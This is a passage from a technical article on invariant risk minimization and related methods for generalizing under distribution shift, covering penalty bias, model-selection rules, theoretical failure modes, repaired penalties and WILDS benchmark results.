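IRM has another problem when some environments contain few examples. Multiplying the average derivatives from two halves of a batch gives an unbiased penalty only if the halves are independent. Sampling without replacement makes them slightly dependent, because an example in one half cannot also be in the other. For an environment with $N$ training examples, whose derivatives have average $\bar d$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected product is

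$$\bar d^{\,2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{N-1}$$

The first term is the penalty on the environment's full training data, so the estimate is too low by the second term. If an environment has only two examples, with derivatives of 1 and −1, the average derivative and the correct penalty are both zero, but the product of the two halves' derivatives is always −1. With λ = 100, this lowers the loss by 100. The network can lower the loss further by moving the two derivatives further apart, which does nothing to make its features invariant.

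Koh and colleagues suspected that this bias was why IRM scored less than half as well as ERM on camera traps, but they did not test this. The cameras in that dataset have between 1 and 8,494 images, with a median of 194. At the median, the bias is only $\sigma^2/193$, but for a camera with ten images it is $\sigma^2/9$. Equal sampling makes this worse by drawing cameras with few images as often as those with many.

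Drawing the two halves independently removes the bias, and the same example can then appear in both. Another option is to merge very small environments, or to leave them out of the penalty but keep them in the risk.

### Starting the IRM penalty late

With IRM, researchers often train with little or no penalty at first and then raise λ suddenly. According to the notes to *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent version of the method, the original code starts λ at or near zero and then raises it to its full value in one step.

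The coloured digits suggest why delaying the penalty helps. The penalty is zero for the correct digit-only predictor, whose logit is $s = 1.10$, but it is also zero at $s = 0$, where the predictor gives both labels a probability of 0.5. Between these two logits, the penalty, which is a squared derivative, rises to about 0.004.

With λ = 1000, the penalty reaches about 4 per environment on the way from $s = 0$ to the correct solution, while the cross-entropy falls by only 0.13. A network that starts with small logits and the full penalty is therefore likely to keep predicting probabilities near 0.5. Starting with ordinary training takes the network past this barrier, to a predictor that uses both digit and colour. From there, the penalty can fall steadily as the weight on colour shrinks, provided the weight on the digit adjusts too.

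When λ jumps after the delay, the gradients can suddenly become much larger, which may require a lower learning rate or dividing the whole loss by λ. Early stopping can select a version saved before the jump, which is in effect an ERM model. This is especially likely if the validation data contain the same spurious correlation as the training data. Only versions saved after the jump should therefore be candidates.

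### Three ways to choose a model

Accuracy on a validation set drawn from the training environments is a poor way to choose λ, because an effective penalty lowers that accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz studied this problem with DomainBed, a test suite they built (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*). They compared nine training methods on seven image datasets, holding out each environment in turn for testing. For each method and test environment, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They ran the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

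For IRM, each combination included a λ between 0.1 and 100,000 and a delay of 1 to 10,000 steps before the penalty took full effect. In a run of 5,000 steps, about 8% of these delays would outlast training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose among the 20 combinations in three ways:

1. **Training-environment validation.** Hold back 20% of each training environment, pool these examples, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
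2. **Leave-one-environment-out.** For each combination, train one model without each training environment and measure its accuracy on the missing one. Choose the combination with the highest average, then retrain on all the training environments. This assumes that training and test environments are draws from the same wider population of environments.
3. **Test-environment validation.** Choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-back examples from the test environment. Researchers call this "oracle" selection, because it uses labels that would not normally be available.

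On the coloured digits, the choice of rule mattered more than the training method. The first three columns average over all three test environments, and the last two cover only the environment with reversed colours.

| Selection rule | ERM | CORAL | IRM | ERM, reversed | IRM, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 52.0% | 51.7% | 51.8% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Leave-one-environment-out | 34.2% | 29.9% | 36.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
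| Test-environment validation | 58.5% | 57.6% | 70.2% | 30.0% | 65.2% |

Under training-environment validation, IRM's average accuracy is 51.8%. It scores 72.0% and 73.2% when tested on the two environments where colour usually agrees with the label, and 10.1% on the one where it usually doesn't. When that third environment is held out for testing, a colour-based model is more accurate than a digit-based one on the validation images, so training-environment validation favours the colour-based model.

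Leave-one-environment-out has the same problem in that case, because colour agrees with the label in both training environments. In the other two cases, one of the two training environments has reversed colours. Each candidate trains on a single environment, so IRM has nothing to compare. A model that learns colour in one environment is right at most 20% of the time in the other, so a model that has learned almost nothing scores higher, at 50%. This probably explains why IRM scored 49.3% and 49.5% in these two cases.

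IRM's 70.2% depends on labelled images from the test environment. At least one of the 20 combinations made IRM rely mainly on the digit, but the training environments could not be used to identify which one. Access to test labels also raised ERM from 10.0% to 30.0% on reversed colours, although ERM has no penalty to tune. IRM's 65.2% on reversed colours therefore shows what the penalty can achieve with well-chosen settings, and should be compared with ERM's 30.0%, not its 10.0%.

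Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider test-environment validation a valid way to benchmark methods. They included it but limited each method to 20 checks, one for each combination of settings, and did not allow early stopping. They argue that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Averaged over all seven datasets, no method beat ERM by more than one point under any of the three selection rules. IRM scored 66.0%, 62.9% and 69.2%, and ERM scored 67.0%, 63.8% and 68.9%.

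If the validation examples have attribute labels, worst-group accuracy is a better criterion. In the coloured digits, the best predictor for the training data always follows colour, so it gets every image wrong in the groups where colour conflicts with the label. The digit-only predictor gets 75% in every group, so worst-group accuracy would select it without any data from the test environment. Koh and colleagues used this criterion for CivilComments, where the training and test data contain the same groups.

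### Validation on separate environments

For new hospitals or cameras, Koh and colleagues chose λ and the stopping point on environments used for neither training nor testing. They compared this with validation on the training environments, using ERM models on six datasets. Validating on separate environments raised test accuracy on tumour detection from 65.8% to 70.3%. On the other datasets, the results were the same or up to about one point better.

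DomainBed's results seem to contradict this, since ERM's average was 3.2 points lower with leave-one-environment-out than with training-environment validation. But most of that difference comes from the coloured digits, and it is only 0.8 points over the other six datasets. The procedures also differ, because Koh and colleagues had enough environments to reserve some for validation, while leave-one-environment-out trains each candidate on fewer environments than the final model.

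Reserving environments is harder when there are few of them. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* points out that IRM then needs at least four: two for training, one for validation and one for testing. Results from a single validation environment can also be misleading. In the tumour-detection task, CORAL and IRM each reached 86.2% on the validation hospital, compared with 84.9% for ERM, but both did worse than ERM on the test hospital.

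### Recent practice and evidence

Selecting models on data from the test environment remains common. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) selected its models this way. *PEER pressure* (2025) tuned its settings on the test data, but it also reports results with two other validation sets, one containing examples from the training environment and the other simulating a new environment by altering training images.

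*Moment Alignment* defends selecting models on test-environment data as more realistic, because few people would deploy a model without trying it on at least a small sample from its new environment. That is a fair point, but anyone with labelled examples from the new environment could also train on them. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, ERM's accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. That slide supplied about 5,000 labelled patches, probably far more than model selection needs. Still, if a method uses test-environment labels to choose λ, a fair comparison should let the baseline train on them too.

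Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested whether a more careful use of leave-one-environment-out could replace test labels. For each task, the study compared 64 combinations of learning rate, dropout and other ordinary settings, and selected one as follows:

1. Keep the 16 combinations with the highest accuracy on pooled validation data from the training environments.
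2. For each of these, measure accuracy on each left-out training environment.
3. Choose the combination with the highest average minus standard deviation across those environments, which favours consistent results.

Zaveri developed this rule on two image datasets and fixed it before testing it on two others. On the new datasets, it beat ordinary pooled validation by an average of 0.10 percentage points (95% interval −0.69 to +0.96), with higher accuracy in five of the 14 test environments and lower accuracy in nine. In all 14, the combination it chose had a better leave-one-out score than pooled validation's choice, so a better score did not reliably mean better test accuracy.

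The benefit of leaving environments out varied between the two development datasets. Zaveri measured how closely each validation score's ranking of the 64 combinations matched the ranking by test accuracy, where 1 means identical rankings. The average leave-one-out score did slightly better than pooled validation on one dataset (0.98 against 0.94) but worse on the other (0.67 against 0.81). Over both datasets, the combination with the highest average leave-one-out score was 2.1 points less accurate than the best combination, compared with 0.9 points for pooled validation.

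None of these models had a CORAL or IRM penalty, so the results may not carry over to λ, which directly controls how strongly training penalises differences between environments. The study's estimates of random variation are still a useful warning. On one of the new datasets, test accuracy typically varied with a standard deviation of 2.3 points when models were retrained with the same settings but different random seeds. With three seeds for each of two values of λ, the difference in average accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. Reducing that error to 0.5 points would take about 40 runs for each value.

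## How invariance training fails and how the failure shows

Even with good validation, we can only choose among the models that training produces. With IRM, all of these models may depend on a spurious feature, even with unlimited data, because such a model can satisfy the training objective. CORAL's penalty doesn't account for the link between colour and label, but most of the theory of these failures concerns IRM.

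### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a classification problem in which the label $y$ is 1 or −1 and the features have normal distributions:

$$z_c \sim N(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim N(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The invariant features $z_c$ have the same relationship to the label in every environment. For the spurious features $z_e$, the vector $\mu_e$ and the variance $\sigma_e^2$ differ between environments. The model's input mixes the two kinds of feature, and the model could in principle recover each from it.

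If the mixture and the representation are linear, the outcome depends on the number of environments. When there are more environments than spurious dimensions, then under mild conditions every representation that satisfies IRM's constraint with a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features. When there are no more environments than spurious dimensions, and the vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and has a lower risk than the correct predictor, so IRM's objective favours the wrong solution. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem gives a sufficient number of environments but doesn't cover what happens with fewer.

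Two spurious features and two environments are enough to show the problem. Let every feature have variance 1, and let the invariant feature have mean $y$. The spurious features have means $0.5y$ and $1.5y$ in the first environment, and $1.5y$ and $0.5y$ in the second. Each of them changes, but their sum has mean $2y$ and variance 2 in both environments, so the best classifier for the sum is the same in both. The error rates are:

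| Features used | Both training environments | Spurious links reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Sum of the spurious features | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| Both | 4.2% | 71.8% |

The second row illustrates another of Rosenfeld and colleagues' results, that a predictor using only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and perform better than the correct predictor in training.

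A third environment with means $y$ and 0 would show that the sum is not invariant, because its best coefficient there would be 1 instead of 2. If the means were $y$ and $y$, the sum would again have mean $2y$ and would still appear invariant. New environments therefore help only if they change the spurious features in new directions.

The coloured digits have one spurious feature and two environments, so they are on the safe side of this threshold, but photographs from a few hospitals probably are not. The training environments don't reveal the failure, because the penalty is zero and validation results from the same environments look equally good. The practical check is to compute the penalty in an environment held out from training.

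### A low penalty that holds only near the training data

With nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that looks almost perfectly invariant in training and behaves like ERM elsewhere:

1. For each training environment, draw large balls around $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$ that contain almost all of its spurious feature vectors.
2. Inside the balls, output only the invariant features.
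3. Outside them, output all the features.
4. Apply the ERM classifier to the result.

If the spurious features have variance 1 and the balls have radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$, where $d_e$ is the number of spurious dimensions, the share of training examples outside the balls is at most

$$p = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon-1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big)$$

For 100 spurious dimensions and $\epsilon = 2$, the predictor can differ from the correct one only on a fraction $p$ of training examples, which is less than four in a million. The IRM penalty shrinks in proportion to $p^2$.

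With two training environments, the centre of a new environment must be about 34 units from the centres of the balls for at least 98% of its examples to fall outside them. A typical example lies about 10 units from the centre of its own environment. Examples outside the balls get the ERM prediction, and if the spurious links reverse strongly enough, almost all of those predictions are wrong.

The theorem proves that this predictor exists but doesn't show that gradient descent finds it. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that a representation can memorise where each one lies. The theorem still shows that a low training penalty doesn't prove invariance.

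*On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization* (Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues) suggests examining $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]$, the matrix of average products between features. In this construction, the matrix is ill-conditioned (its largest eigenvalue is many times its smallest), but a good representation can have the same property. In the three-variable regression with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and features $(x_1, c\,x_2)$, the ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue rises from about 7 at $c=1$ to 93 at $c=0.1$, as the representation approaches the correct one. A high ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't identify the cause.

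### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

Unlike full IRM, IRMv1 only checks whether rescaling the output would reduce the risk, and errors on different inputs can cancel in that check.

Kamath and colleagues demonstrated this with a version of the coloured digits in which the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time, and colour agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. Labels are −1 and 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Let $a$ be the prediction for a high digit in red, and $b$ the prediction for a high digit in green. By symmetry, a low digit in green gets $-a$ and a low digit in red gets $-b$. If colour disagrees with the label in a fraction $\beta$ of images, the derivative is zero when

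$$(0.9-0.8\beta)\,a^2 + (0.1+0.8\beta)\,b^2 = (0.9-\beta)\,a + (\beta-0.1)\,b$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so a solution for two values of $\beta$ is a solution for all of them. Collecting the terms that contain $\beta$ gives $0.8(a^2-b^2) = a-b$, which means that either $a=b$ or $a+b=1.25$. The first case leads to the constant predictor, $a=b=0$, and the correct one, $a=b=0.8$. The second leads to two predictors that use colour, with values of 0.956 and 0.294 in either order. IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ selects whichever of the four has the lowest training loss:

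| Predictor | High digit, red | High digit, green | Loss, environment 1 | Loss, environment 2 | Loss, colours reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, $\lambda\to\infty$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the first environment, the average label is 0.95 for red high digits and 0.38 for green ones. The IRMv1 predictions are slightly too high for red and clearly too low for green. Red high digits are more common, so the two errors cancel. In the second environment, the averages are 0.93 for red and 0.50 for green, and the errors cancel again.

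Adding more environments does not solve this, because IRMv1 selects the same predictor for any number of training environments, provided colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each. A higher $\lambda$ makes the model rely on colour more, because it moves the solution away from ERM and towards the third row.

Accuracy doesn't show the failure, because all these predictors except the constant one follow the digit and so are right 90% of the time, even when the colours reverse. The loss does show the difference, but a more direct check is to plot the average label against the prediction for each environment, as Arjovsky and colleagues did. At a prediction of 0.29, the average label is 0.38 in one environment and 0.50 in the other, although the penalty is zero.

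Kamath and colleagues then trained networks on images with these probabilities, using 100 random combinations of settings and training splits. ERM and IRMv1 had about the same test loss, and for each method, the model with the best training objective did about as well as always predicting zero. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer when the network processed the colour separately from the greyscale image.

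Full IRM can also choose badly when several predictors are invariant. In another of their examples, the features $X_1$ and $X_2$ each take the values −1, 0 and 1, and the average label given either feature is always 0.3 times that feature's value. The features differ only in that the share of zeros in $X_2$ varies between environments. If zeros are rare in training, the predictor based on $X_2$ has the lower loss and IRM selects it. In an environment where $X_2$ is almost always zero, its loss rises to nearly 0.50, the same as for a constant, while the predictor based on $X_1$ stays at 0.47. Plots of labels against predictions for the $X_2$ predictor would coincide across environments, so the sign to look for is that most predictions in the new environment are close to zero.

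### Collapse to a constant

A model that always predicts a probability of 0.5 has no IRM penalty and a cross-entropy loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) reports that IRMv1 often ended there, even when the penalty began only late in training.

They compared two ways of enforcing the constraint. The usual *penalty method* adds the squared derivatives, multiplied by a large number. The *augmented Lagrangian method* uses a moderate multiplier of about 10 and adds a second term, $\sum_e \nu_e g_e$, where $g_e$ is the derivative in environment $e$. Each $\nu_e$ starts at zero and accumulates the remaining violations during training, so a persistent violation meets growing pressure without a huge penalty at the start. On the original coloured digits, the results were:

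| Method | Training loss | Test loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.36 | 1.44 | 85% | 10% |
| IRMv1, penalty method | 0.69 | 0.69 | 73% | 23% |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.62 | 0.69 | 64% | 66% |
| ERM with uninformative colour in training | 0.57 | 0.58 | 74% | 74% |

The second row shows why accuracy can mislead. The model probably follows colour, as its accuracies of 73% and 23% suggest, but its outputs are so close to zero that its loss is the same as for guessing. The accuracies also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 14 and 16 points, as expected when tiny differences determine the predicted label.

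A loss of 0.69 does not prove collapse. The augmented Lagrangian model had the same test loss but was right 66% of the time, so some of its errors must have been confident. The spread of the logits distinguishes the two cases, because a collapsed model's logits are all close to zero.

Random variation in the data can also make the constant predictor the only exact solution. Kamath and colleagues took three environments from which exact IRMv1 could learn the correct predictor, then changed their probabilities by at most half a percentage point to imitate finite samples. No useful predictor then satisfied all three constraints, so the exact method predicted zero. A finite $\lambda$ allows small violations, so $\lambda$ should grow only as the amount of data grows.

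### Models that fit all their training data

An invariance penalty, like example weights, can lose its effect in a model that fits every training example. In IRMv1, an example on the correct side of the boundary with a logit of size $s$ contributes a derivative of size $s/(1+e^s)$. This is 0.27 at $s=1.1$ but less than 0.0005 at $s=10$. Once every example has a large margin, the penalty is close to zero whichever features produced the fit.

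Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) proved a general version in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*. If the losses of the training environments add up to at most $\delta$, the squared derivative in each is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ bounds how fast the derivative changes with the classifier. With $L = 1$ and a total loss of 0.01, each environment's penalty is at most 0.02.

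A better penalty would not necessarily solve this. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, studied linear classifiers with more input dimensions than training examples. Each input is

$$x = y\mu_c + \theta\, y\mu_s + \text{noise}$$

where $\mu_c$ is the invariant signal, $\mu_s$ is the spurious one, and $\theta$ sets the strength and direction of the spurious link. The training data come from two environments with different values of $\theta$, and the *robust error* is the highest error rate for any $\theta$ between −1 and 1.

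They proved that in some of these problems, every learning rule that separates the training data by a given positive margin, however small, has a robust error of at least 50% with probability at least 99%. In the same problems, a rule that does not fit all the data can achieve any chosen robust error above zero.

This happens because in high dimensions, the noise in one example is almost orthogonal to the noise in every other. To fit an example by a margin, the classifier's weight vector has to include some of that example's input vector, which also adds a share of $\mu_c$ and $\theta\mu_s$. Suppose that 800 examples have $\theta=1$ and 100 have $\theta=0$. If all count equally, the weight vector contains 900 shares of the invariant signal and 800 of the spurious one. Removing the spurious signal would require removing the contributions of examples from the large environment, and the classifier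 would no longer fit those examples. If the spurious signal is somewhat stronger than the invariant one, reversing it makes most predictions wrong.

An invariant classifier that fits all the training data exists in these problems, but the data don't contain enough information to distinguish it from the other classifiers that fit.

The remedy has two stages:

1. Split each environment's data in half.
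2. On the first half, train a separate classifier for each environment, $w_1$ and $w_2$. These may fit their data perfectly.
3. On the second half, choose two numbers $v_1$ and $v_2$ and use the classifier $v_1w_1+v_2w_2$. Choose them to predict well, subject to the constraint that examples with label 1 have the same average score in both environments.

With enough data, the constraint forces $v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2=0$. For $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0.5$, the solution is $v_1=-0.5$ and $v_2=1$. The spurious signals cancel, and half of the invariant signal remains. As in REx, the solution needs a negative weight. The second stage fits only two numbers, so it cannot memorise the examples.

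Wald and colleagues ran simulations with 800 and 100 examples, increasing the number of input dimensions. IRMv1, V-REx, CORAL, Group DRO and a maximum mean discrepancy penalty all had higher robust accuracy than ERM when there were few dimensions. With many dimensions, all of them reached 100% training accuracy and their advantage disappeared. The two-stage method, with a V-REx penalty in its second stage, kept its robust accuracy.

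In one experiment on Waterbirds, a linear classifier was trained on random features of a fixed network, with a penalty on the difference in false negative rates between backgrounds. The penalty reduced that difference until the number of features reached about 1,000, when the classifier began to fit all its training data. In the two-stage method, the same penalty reduced the difference by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

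The theorem covers linear models in problems chosen to be hard, and early stopping can prevent a perfect fit. This failure shows up as training accuracy near 100% in every environment and results that barely change with $\lambda$. A much larger penalty on held-out examples from the training environments than on the training examples confirms that the model has reduced the penalty by memorising.

### Repaired penalties

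Khezeli and colleagues replaced the IRMv1 penalty with the amount by which refitting the classifier in an environment would reduce its risk. For squared loss, their penalty, IRMv2, is

$$\big\|\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]^{1/2}\,(w-w^e_\Phi)\big\|^2 \;=\; R^e(w\circ\Phi)-R^e(w^e_\Phi\circ\Phi)$$

where $w^e_\Phi$ is the best classifier for environment $e$. The penalty therefore has the same units as the risk, which makes $\lambda$ easier to interpret.

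The penalty does not always give gradient descent a useful direction. In the three-variable regression with $\sigma^2=10$, features $(x_1, c\,x_2)$ and the correct classifier $(1,0)$, the penalty is 9.09 for every $c$ except zero, where it is 0. Its derivative with respect to $c$ is zero at every nonzero $c$, so the penalty's gradient does not push $c$ toward zero to remove $X_2$ gradually.

On four DomainBed datasets, with validation on the training environments, accuracy averaged 77.0% for ERM, 76.8% for IRMv2 and 75.4% for IRMv1. On the coloured digits with reversed colours, all three scored just under 10%. When models were selected using test-environment labels, IRMv1 reached 63.3% on these digits, IRMv2 20.9% and ERM 12.4%. Another variant, which adapts the IRMv1 penalty weight to the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]$, averaged 68.4% on the four datasets, mainly because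 it often failed on rotated digits.

Huh and Baidya replaced the invariance condition with a requirement that the average product of output and label be the same in every environment, which is a simple form of class-conditional matching. For a linear model this constraint is also linear, so the problem has a single optimum and training can no longer get stuck at the constant predictor. On the coloured digits, the new condition with the augmented Lagrangian gave a lower test loss than IRMv1 (0.64 against 0.69) but did not improve accuracy (65% against 66%). The condition assumes that class proportions and invariant features have the same distribution in every environment, and it still needs more environments than spurious dimensions. On two photograph benchmarks whose environments overlap little, neither method clearly improved on ERM.

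Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, extended a penalty that Lai and Wang had proposed in 2024. That penalty averages the absolute values of the derivatives before squaring, which is a form of *total variation*, a measure of how much a function changes overall. The 2025 extension lets a second network set $\lambda$ during training. The table shows accuracy in the worst test environment, averaged over ten runs:

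| Task | IRM | Total variation, fixed $\lambda$ | Total variation, learned $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | 85.6% | 86.2% | 88.8% |
| Smiling faces (CelebA) | 74.1% | 74.6% | 75.6% |
| Land cover from satellite data | 64.3% | 63.9% | 66.4% |
| Income above $50,000 | 80.5% | 80.5% | 82.0% |

Most of the gain comes from the learned $\lambda$. The second network is trained to maximise $\lambda$ times a penalty that is never negative, so training pushes $\lambda$ up until it ends or the network's parameters reach their limits. The method may therefore work mainly as an automatic schedule for strengthening the penalty. The comparison omits ERM and Group DRO, so it shows an improvement over IRM but not over simpler training.

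Yoshida and Slavakis apply REx's negative weights to the penalty instead of the risk. They square the derivative for each example before averaging, which makes the penalty linear in the data distribution. They then take the least favourable weighted sum over environments, as minimax REx does with risks. Another version penalises the variance of the penalties across environments. They report better accuracy and calibration than earlier IRM variants on synthetic data and four image datasets.

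The coloured digits show both the benefit and a drawback of the first version. The averaged squared derivatives are 0.49 and 0.28 in the two environments for the colour-only predictor, and 0.23 in both for the digit-only predictor. With weights of 2 and −1, the colour-only predictor's penalty rises to 0.70, while the digit-only predictor's stays at 0.23. But the digit-only predictor, which is the correct one, now has a penalty because the flipped labels give individual examples non-zero derivatives. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.2, always predicting 0.5 has a lower total than the digit-only predictor. This repair therefore makes collapse more likely when labels are noisy.

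### How much diversity and data invariance needs

Most guarantees for invariant learning assume unlimited data, but Wald and colleagues' guarantee for the two-stage method covers finite samples. For a given robust error, it requires the squared invariant signal, relative to the noise, to exceed a constant times $\sqrt{d/N_{\min}}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $N_{\min}$ is the number of examples in the smaller environment. Adding data to the larger environment doesn't relax this requirement.

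Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, analyse how diversity between environments can make up for a lack of data. They measure this diversity by $\gamma$, which is based on the largest difference between environments in the mean of a spurious feature, given the invariant features. If $\gamma=0$, even unlimited data may not identify the invariant features.

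When the label shifts the spurious features by different amounts in each environment, the number of examples needed per environment changes in proportion to

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $k$ is the number of invariant dimensions and $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the requirement, while doubling their diversity divides it by four. Two very different hospitals can therefore be more useful than six similar ones. The result assumes normally distributed data and environments that vary every spurious direction sufficiently, so a large change in one feature cannot compensate for another that never changes.

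Zhou and colleagues suggest computing each feature's correlation with the label in every environment, finding the range of those correlations for each feature, and taking the median of the ranges. In the coloured digits, the correlation of colour with the label is 0.6 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, a range of 0.2, while the digit's range is zero. With several digit-like features and one colour feature, the median would be zero and would hide the change in colour's correlation, which is the one difference that matters, so it is safer to look at the whole list of ranges.

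They also proved that the task may be computationally infeasible even with enough data. In some problems with two environments and a single invariant direction, an exhaustive search finds that direction from a moderate number of examples, but its running time grows exponentially. Any fast algorithm that found it would contradict an assumption about the difficulty of recovering sparse signals. Similar problems motivate this assumption, but nobody has derived it from the field's standard conjectures.

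The construction's obvious spurious feature is one extra coordinate, which a simple comparison of covariances can detect. The hard part is finding the predictive direction among the remaining coordinates, which would be hard for ERM too. The theorem shows that invariant learning can be intractable in the worst case, but it gives little reason to attribute IRM's failures on photographs to intractability.

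A few measurements can distinguish the more common failures:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty is near zero in training but large in a new environment | Too few environments, or environments that barely overlap | Compute the penalty in several left-out environments |
| The penalty is near zero, but a higher $\lambda$ raises the test loss without changing accuracy | Errors that cancel in the IRMv1 condition | Plot average labels against predictions for each environment |
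| Training and test losses are both about 0.69 with two balanced classes | Collapse to a constant | Look at the spread of the logits, then try a lower $\lambda$, a later start or the augmented Lagrangian |
| Training accuracy is near 100% and $\lambda$ has little effect | Memorised training data | Compare the penalty on training and held-back examples, then try early stopping or two stages |
| The penalty is small from the start, even for an ERM model that has not memorised its data | Environments that are too similar | List how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between environments |
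| Labels match predictions in a new environment, but the loss is high | An invariant feature that is rarely informative there | Compare how often the model makes confident predictions in each environment |

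## Measured results on spurious correlations

The CivilComments experiment in WILDS separates the effect of a penalty from that of the weights, because Koh and colleagues also trained a model with the same weights and no penalty.

### The same weights with and without a penalty

The task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic. Comments that mention certain identities are toxic more often than other comments, so a model can learn to treat the mention as a sign of toxicity. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on 269,038 comments. They measured its accuracy separately on the toxic and the non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities, which gives 16 overlapping groups. The table gives means over five random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

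| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 56.0% (3.6) | 92.2% |
| Equal weight for toxic and non-toxic comments | 69.2% (0.9) | 89.8% |
| Equal weight for four groups (label and mention of Black identity) | 66.2% (1.2) | 89.2% |
| The same four groups, with CORAL | 65.6% (1.3) | 88.7% |
| The same four groups, with IRM | 66.3% (2.1) | 88.8% |
| Group DRO over the four groups | 70.0% (2.0) | 89.9% |

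Weighting the four groups equally, without any penalty, gains 10.2 points over ERM. Adding CORAL to those weights changes the result by −0.6 points (rough 95% interval −2.4 to +1.2), and adding IRM changes it by +0.1 (−2.5 to +2.7). The weights therefore account for nearly all of the apparent gains over ERM of 10.3 points for IRM and 9.6 for CORAL, though each penalty could still have a small effect in either direction.

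The validation results support Koh and colleagues' conclusion that the penalties had little effect. Worst-group accuracy on the validation set was 66.6% with reweighting alone, 64.7% with CORAL and 65.9% with IRM, so a search that included λ = 0 would probably have selected it. However, the four groups are defined partly by the label, which makes them a poor choice for either penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether a class-conditional penalty would have helped.

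The four groups were not ideal for weighting either, since weighting by label alone did better. The next table suggests why. It shows the share of toxic comments among test comments that mention each identity, and the accuracy of a Group DRO model that balanced only the two labels.

| Identity mentioned | Share toxic | Accuracy, non-toxic | Accuracy, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 32% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
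| White | 28% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| LGBTQ | 27% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Muslim | 23% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Male | 15% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 15% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Female | 14% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 9% | 92.6% | 69.2% |

The model tends to mislabel non-toxic comments about an identity more often when a larger share of the comments about that identity are toxic. It would do this if it treated the mention as evidence of toxicity, although annotators may also disagree more about some topics. Non-toxic comments that mention Black identity were the hardest non-toxic group, so Koh and colleagues built their four groups around that identity. Fewer than 4% of training comments mention it, but weighting the four groups equally gives those comments half of the total weight. Accuracy improved slightly on those comments and fell on some other groups, such as non-toxic comments that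 mention LGBTQ people.

### The other WILDS datasets

On the remaining datasets, Koh and colleagues compared the penalties only with ERM. The measures differ between tasks, but higher is always better.

| Task and measure | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species at new cameras (macro F1) | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumours at a new hospital (accuracy) | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
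| Genetic changes in cell images from new batches (accuracy) | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Biological activity of new kinds of molecule (average precision) | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Land use in later years (accuracy, worst region) | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Wealth in new countries (correlation, worse of urban and rural) | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Sentiment of new reviewers (accuracy, 10th percentile) | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
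| Code completion in new repositories (accuracy) | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

IRM scored below ERM on all eight tasks, and CORAL scored below ERM on seven. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* also found no clear advantage over ERM. The tenth WILDS dataset, which involves locating wheat heads in photographs, has no CORAL or IRM result because neither method adapts easily to that task.

Some of these drops in score may come from the reweighting. CORAL, IRM and Group DRO all sampled environments equally, and Group DRO also scored below ERM on every task in the table. On camera traps, giving every species equal weight lowered the score from 31.0 to 26.2 with no penalty added.

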